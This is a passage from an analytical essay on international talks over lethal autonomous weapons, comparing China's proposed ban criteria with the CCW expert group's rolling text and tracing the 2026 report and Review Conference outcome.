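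It is less clear how much the prohibition on unpredictable weapons would add to existing law. Brazil told the same meeting that IHL already prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Unpredictability resembles evolution, one of China's five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, but the ICRC would ban an unpredictable weapon even if it lacked the other four.

### A nearly empty class

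Mako calls China's definition of unacceptable weapons "remarkably narrow". He argues that it leaves out many autonomous capabilities that might in practice fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality, including some that China is developing. An academic article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* similarly describes the definition as an "extremely high threshold". Few armies would want a weapon that kills regardless of target, because it could kill the soldiers who launched it, so the class of unacceptable weapons will probably stay nearly empty.

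China's ban would not restrict the weapons that Mako has in mind, but that would not make them lawful, because IHL would still govern them.

Bruun looked for a more useful dividing line in an exercise that SIPRI held in January 2024. Experts from governments on six continents and from other organisations considered versions of two imaginary loitering munitions, one for attacking armoured vehicles and one for attacking people. They disagreed about permissible targets, places of use and some methods of processing data, but they seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with humans. Bruun concluded that states could base both tiers on the user's ability to reasonably anticipate and control what a weapon does. Under that approach, states could prohibit a tank-hunting drone that behaved unpredictably even if it did not attack everything it detected.

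A narrow ban does have a political advantage, though, because the major powers might accept a ban that restricts them little. Singapore argued in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. It was not defending China's criteria, but its argument supports them. It is also hard to get states to agree even on a restatement of existing law. Brazil complained that the GGE had diluted the prohibitions in its final text and failed to recognise obligations that already exist under IHL, so a first agreed prohibition on autonomous weapons would have some value.

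A ban on only the unacceptable weapons might not lead to a broader one. In 1995, the states that wanted the protocol on blinding lasers to ban their production had the issue recorded for a future conference, but the protocol still does not ban it.

There is more room for new law on the weapons that states would regulate than on those they would ban. *Laws for LAWS*, published by the German Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), describes broad support for requiring human control over the systems that states do not prohibit. Such rules can make general duties more precise. Bruun notes that earlier treaties specified which precautions armies must take with particular weapons, such as marking and fencing minefields.

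China's requirement that humans can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time could add to existing law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to suspend an unlawful attack, but it does not expressly require them to use only weapons that they can call back. A binding rule requiring this would forbid the drone without a link, and possibly some missiles that find their own targets after launch. It would change the law more than a ban on the learning swarm would. But China proposed that countries decide on their own measures for acceptable weapons, which is close to the freedom that Russia wants over human control.

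## What have states agreed since, and where does China stand?

In 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". This let the group write rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the mandate when he opened the group's last session in August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. He collected the elements in a draft called the rolling text, which he revised several times between 2024 and 2026.

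### The rolling text

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus". Nothing would be final until the group agreed on everything.

The draft first describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if an operator set the target parameters in advance, and even if someone can use it without killing anybody. Both versions of the tank-hunting drone fit this description, because even the one with a radio link can attack without its operator doing anything. Neither version was a LAWS under China's 2018 definition.

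Part III contains the prohibitions. Paragraph 1 bans the use, "in all circumstances", of LAWS that are of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that armed forces cannot otherwise use in compliance with IHL. The redundancy argument fits this paragraph even better than it fits China's unacceptable class, because the paragraph covers a weapon only if IHL already rules out its use. With China's class, we first have to ask whether killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" means the same as being indiscriminate by nature.

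Paragraph 4 would have changed the law more. Under it, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that armed forces could not use lawfully. They could keep or acquire the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy those afterwards. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the blinding laser protocol, China's model, expressly bans production.

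Even this paragraph did not mention development. A state could arguably have designed an unlawful weapon and written its software, as long as it never built the weapon. Paragraph 8 covers design and development, but it only requires states to take the prohibitions "into account".

Most of the regulation is in paragraph 7, which lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. The measures include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. Two others deal with learning and deactivation, which China uses as criteria to identify the weapons it would ban.

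| China's characteristic | Role in China's 2022 ban | Role in the December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Required | Not required, even for a weapon to count as a LAWS |
| Autonomy | Required, throughout the task | Part of the description of every LAWS |
| Impossibility of termination | Required | States should ensure timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
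| Indiscriminate killing | Required | Enough for a ban by itself, if the weapon is inherently indiscriminate |
| Evolution | Required | States should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human |

The rolling text would therefore ban more weapons than China's proposal would. China's ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics, so it would not cover a swarm that attacked anything it met but had a reliable off switch. The rolling text would prohibit the use of that swarm because it is an inherently indiscriminate weapon.

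The rolling text is in one respect more lenient towards the drone without a link than China's paper is. China requires that humans can suspend an acceptable system at any time. The rolling text lists timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so an army could choose only the second. It could fit the drone with a timer that destroys it after an hour, and still have no way to call it back when a bus pulls up beside the tank. The army would also have to consider the measures on duration and area, but those do not require a recall link either.

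The measure on learning is easier to apply than China's fifth characteristic. Engineers can test whether a drone's software can add lorries to its list of targets mid-flight, but it would be much harder to test for learning "in a degree exceeding human expectations". The measure also allows harmless learning, such as getting better at recognising tanks under camouflage nets, since that need not change the mission.

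Another measure would restrict LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, this would keep them from attacking enemy soldiers, even though existing law allows such attacks. But like the rest of the list, it is only something states "should" do.

### How far beyond existing law?

At the GGE's March 2026 session, delegations disagreed over whether the text could contain anything not already in IHL. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that some opposed terms such as "human control", arguing that existing IHL texts do not use them. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak. Varella coordinates the campaign group Reaching Critical Will and wants a treaty.

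Pakistan answered that states should judge the safeguards by whether they meet the challenges of this century, regardless of the wording IHL has used before. The ICRC said the text should restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures. By the end of the week, more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the rolling text, up from just over 40 at the start. Belgium warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

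In August, before the last session, the ICRC still thought the draft worth defending, and wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft's elements captured much of the substance of the group's discussions. But it recommended additions for any future treaty, including a rule restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", according to the ICRC's summary of the paper. A tank is a military objective by nature. A farmhouse becomes one only when soldiers use it, and can stop being one when they leave, so it is a much riskier target for a weapon that works from stored images. IHL allows attacks on both kinds of objective, so the ICRC's rule would be new law.

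### The paragraph the chair removed

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised report without its former paragraph 34, on manufacture. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had removed it because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which implied treaty language, and replacing it with "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He added that the paragraph might become part of future negotiations on an instrument.

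His dilemma arose because it was unclear whether existing law already forbids states to make or transfer these weapons. If it does, "should" understates their duty, but if it does not, "shall" describes a duty that does not yet exist. For manufacture, the second case is closer to the truth, at least under the express rules of Additional Protocol I, so the part of the draft that the group lost would have added the most to the law.

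Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but none of them threatened to block the report, and Brazil expected future work to resolve the issue. Armenia did not mention the deleted paragraph, but would have liked the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands. Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could cause the whole package to fail.

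In den Bosch did not name the delegations that objected to "shall". China had a reason to object because it had limited its 2018 ban to use, but any other state that wanted no new duties also had a reason.

The United States was fairly positive about the revised draft. Its delegate thought the text dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation, but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and distinguish them clearly from everything else. Portugal supported the draft and said the group was "not codifying or developing new international law".

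### Turkey's statement and the final report

In den Bosch used the last formal session, held hours before the group adopted its report, to record how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes a LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The tank-hunting drone would therefore stay in the category even if soldiers normally fly it by hand.

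He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks that a commander picks out for attack. If the drone is sent to attack tanks in general and selects which ones to hit without human input, it still fits the description of a LAWS.

Turkey then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements did not create new legal obligations or change existing ones. It took "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already had. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it would not accept that the paragraphs reflected settled customary law.

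It read references to human control and judgement in the same way, as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey added that the report should not restrict legitimate research and development or become a step towards a binding instrument.

Turkey was right on the main point, though one delegation's statement does not settle what the text means for other states. The group's mandate left the nature of any instrument open, and a report by experts is not a treaty. Turkey's refusal to recognise the rules as customary law is easier to dispute, because the prohibition on using inherently indiscriminate weapons binds states as custom whether or not they accept this paragraph as a statement of it.

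In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date, and sent the delegates to another room to finish. According to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting, he dated the adoption to Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September and describes the final report as "significantly watered down". UNODA (2026) lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

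The report did not change the law on making and using autonomous weapons. Governments don't have to follow its more detailed measures, although these could still influence how armies design and use the weapons. The description of a LAWS may prove more useful, because a treaty would need one and the group had failed to agree on one in 2018. Russia and the United States could each have blocked it but did not. China did not block it either, although the description is far wider than the definition China had proposed.

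### "Codify", "negotiate", "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on new rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal for a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works with Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but his account of the drafting is the most detailed.

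The delegates spent much of the week discussing what the protocol would do. By Thursday evening the draft included a heavily qualified sentence under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and develop new rules only "where necessary". Codifying a rule means writing down one that already binds states, and clarifying it means spelling out how it applies. A protocol that did only these things could include China's ban on unacceptable weapons almost unchanged, since IHL already forbids nearly every use of them. A ban on manufacture, or a requirement that humans can always call a weapon back, would be much harder to include.

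On Friday afternoon the draft changed again, to a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" the law, set out measures to strengthen its implementation, and develop further rules "where appropriate". The CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached, and Løvold reports that nobody really seemed to know what a framework protocol was.

The supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions on the wording. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions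 and restrictions" had been removed.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. "Elaborate" is not necessarily weaker than the verb it replaced, although that change got most of the attention. The General Assembly used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But it told that committee to produce a convention, while the CCW parties' "instrument" could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and any one of them can block the choice.

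The conference ended without any commitment to binding rules or a decision on whether the instrument should contain prohibitions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

### China's line since 2022

China's statements after 2022 are more general than its two papers on LAWS. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs advocated a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI and said the relevant weapons should remain under human control, which is also the 2022 paper's main condition for an acceptable system.

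A year later China told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" of LAWS and on the scope of regulation. This is close to China's position in 2016, when it supported a protocol but called a definition the precondition for any other discussion. It is more cautious than China's position in April 2018, when it expressed its desire to negotiate and conclude a ban without requiring that conditions first be mature.

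The condition suits a government that wants to support a treaty without hurrying towards one. China did not say in the statement what would make conditions mature, or who would decide. The GGE has since partly met the one concrete requirement by adopting a working characterisation in September 2026. But states can still revise it, and they have not agreed on the scope of regulation.

In November 2025, a month after the statement, China supported the GGE in its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting of CCW parties and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper did not mention a binding instrument. In an arms control white paper from the same month, which China Daily reproduces, China favours "steadily improving" the law on conventional weapons while balancing humanitarian concerns against legitimate security needs. This wording is compatible with almost any position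 on LAWS.

Neither the October statement nor the November working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The working paper cites China's position papers on military AI and on AI ethics as examples of its proposals, but not the 2022 paper on LAWS. These omissions are weak evidence that China has dropped the distinction, because both documents are short and also cover other subjects, such as landmines. Parts of the distinction remain. In October, China still wanted to prevent "indiscriminate killing and injuring" by AI weapons and, as in 2022, asked countries to show restraint in developing them.

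In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Mako still treats the narrow threshold as China's position. He adds that China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, and that it is harder to hold a commander responsible when a system is highly but not fully autonomous. Without a newer list of criteria, the 2022 paper remains the best guide to what China would prohibit.

China's part in the November bargaining is harder to establish. Løvold and the Associated Press attribute the resistance mainly to Russia and the United States. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. China is not among the named opponents, but the campaign named only three. This is consistent with China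 being willing to accept a protocol, but also with China keeping quiet while Russia, which had objected even to the word "negotiate", did the blocking.
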